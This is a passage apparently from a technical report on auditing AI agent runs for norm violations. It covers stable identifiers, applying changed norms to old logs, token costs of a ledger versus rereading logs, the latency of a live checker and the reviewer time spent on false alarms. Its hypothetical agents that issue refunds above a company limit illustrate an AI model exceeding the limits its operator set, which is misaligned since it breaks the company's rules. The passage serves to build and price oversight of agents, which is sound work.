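The facts and the norm are both structured, and a program gives the verdict. The improvement was almost certain in advance, because the researchers sorted the violations into missing, late and other cases by reading the regulators' summaries, and took the facts for the check from the same summaries. The second version was therefore bound to find the 16 late cases. The history is also continuous by design, and they tested this with only 19 scripted state changes. The continuity depends on every program using the approved procedure for changes, because one that writes directly to the database could alter the history.

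The design should work for agents, but a node's identity needs to stay the same when the extractor changes. An extractor may call a refund "refund_1" today and "refund_a" after an update. If the node's identity used that name, the program would treat an old violation as new and lose any earlier dismissal. The log entry's number is safer because it doesn't change.

When the norm itself changes, the program should apply the version that was in force at the time of each action. If a company lowers its limit for unverified refunds from $100 to $50 on 1 June, a $70 refund on 20 May still broke no norm. The program can also apply the new limit to old records to estimate how often agents will break it, as long as the company doesn't treat the results as violations.

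Stored records are enough for this change because they already contain the amount and the time. They may not be enough if the new norm requires a manager's approval and the schema had no slot for it. Someone then has to extract the records again, which is possible only if the company still has the logs. If the company has deleted the logs after six months, the verdict for those runs should be "unknown".

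### What an audit costs

None of these systems comes with a price per trajectory, but the token counts from Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments allow an estimate. With about 34,000 tokens for a ledger and its first check, 2,100 for each later check and 30,100 for each reading of the log, one trajectory would cost the following at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens:

| Norms, checked separately | Rereading the log | Using a ledger |
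|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 2 | 6.0 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 8 | 24 cents | 4.9 cents |
| 20 | 60 cents | 7.4 cents |

The ledger is cheaper once an auditor checks two or more norms, though its advantage is somewhat smaller in practice because providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The saving is largest when an auditor applies a new norm to old runs. Checking the norm against 100,000 stored ledgers would cost about $210, compared with about $3,000 for the logs. A rule checker could check the ledgers without any model calls.

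Live checking also takes time. AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task that otherwise took two to four seconds, plus a 3.7-second delay at startup. Zheng and colleagues measured this on a single short task, so the delay on longer runs could be quite different.

The largest cost is likely to be reviewers' time. The published results imply that TraceAegis, with DeepSeek-V3, wrongly flagged about 3.3 percent of the hospital agent's normal runs. At that rate, 100,000 normal runs would produce about 3,300 false alarms, which would take 550 hours to review at ten minutes each. A source link that takes the reviewer straight to the right passage could therefore save more money than a cheaper model.
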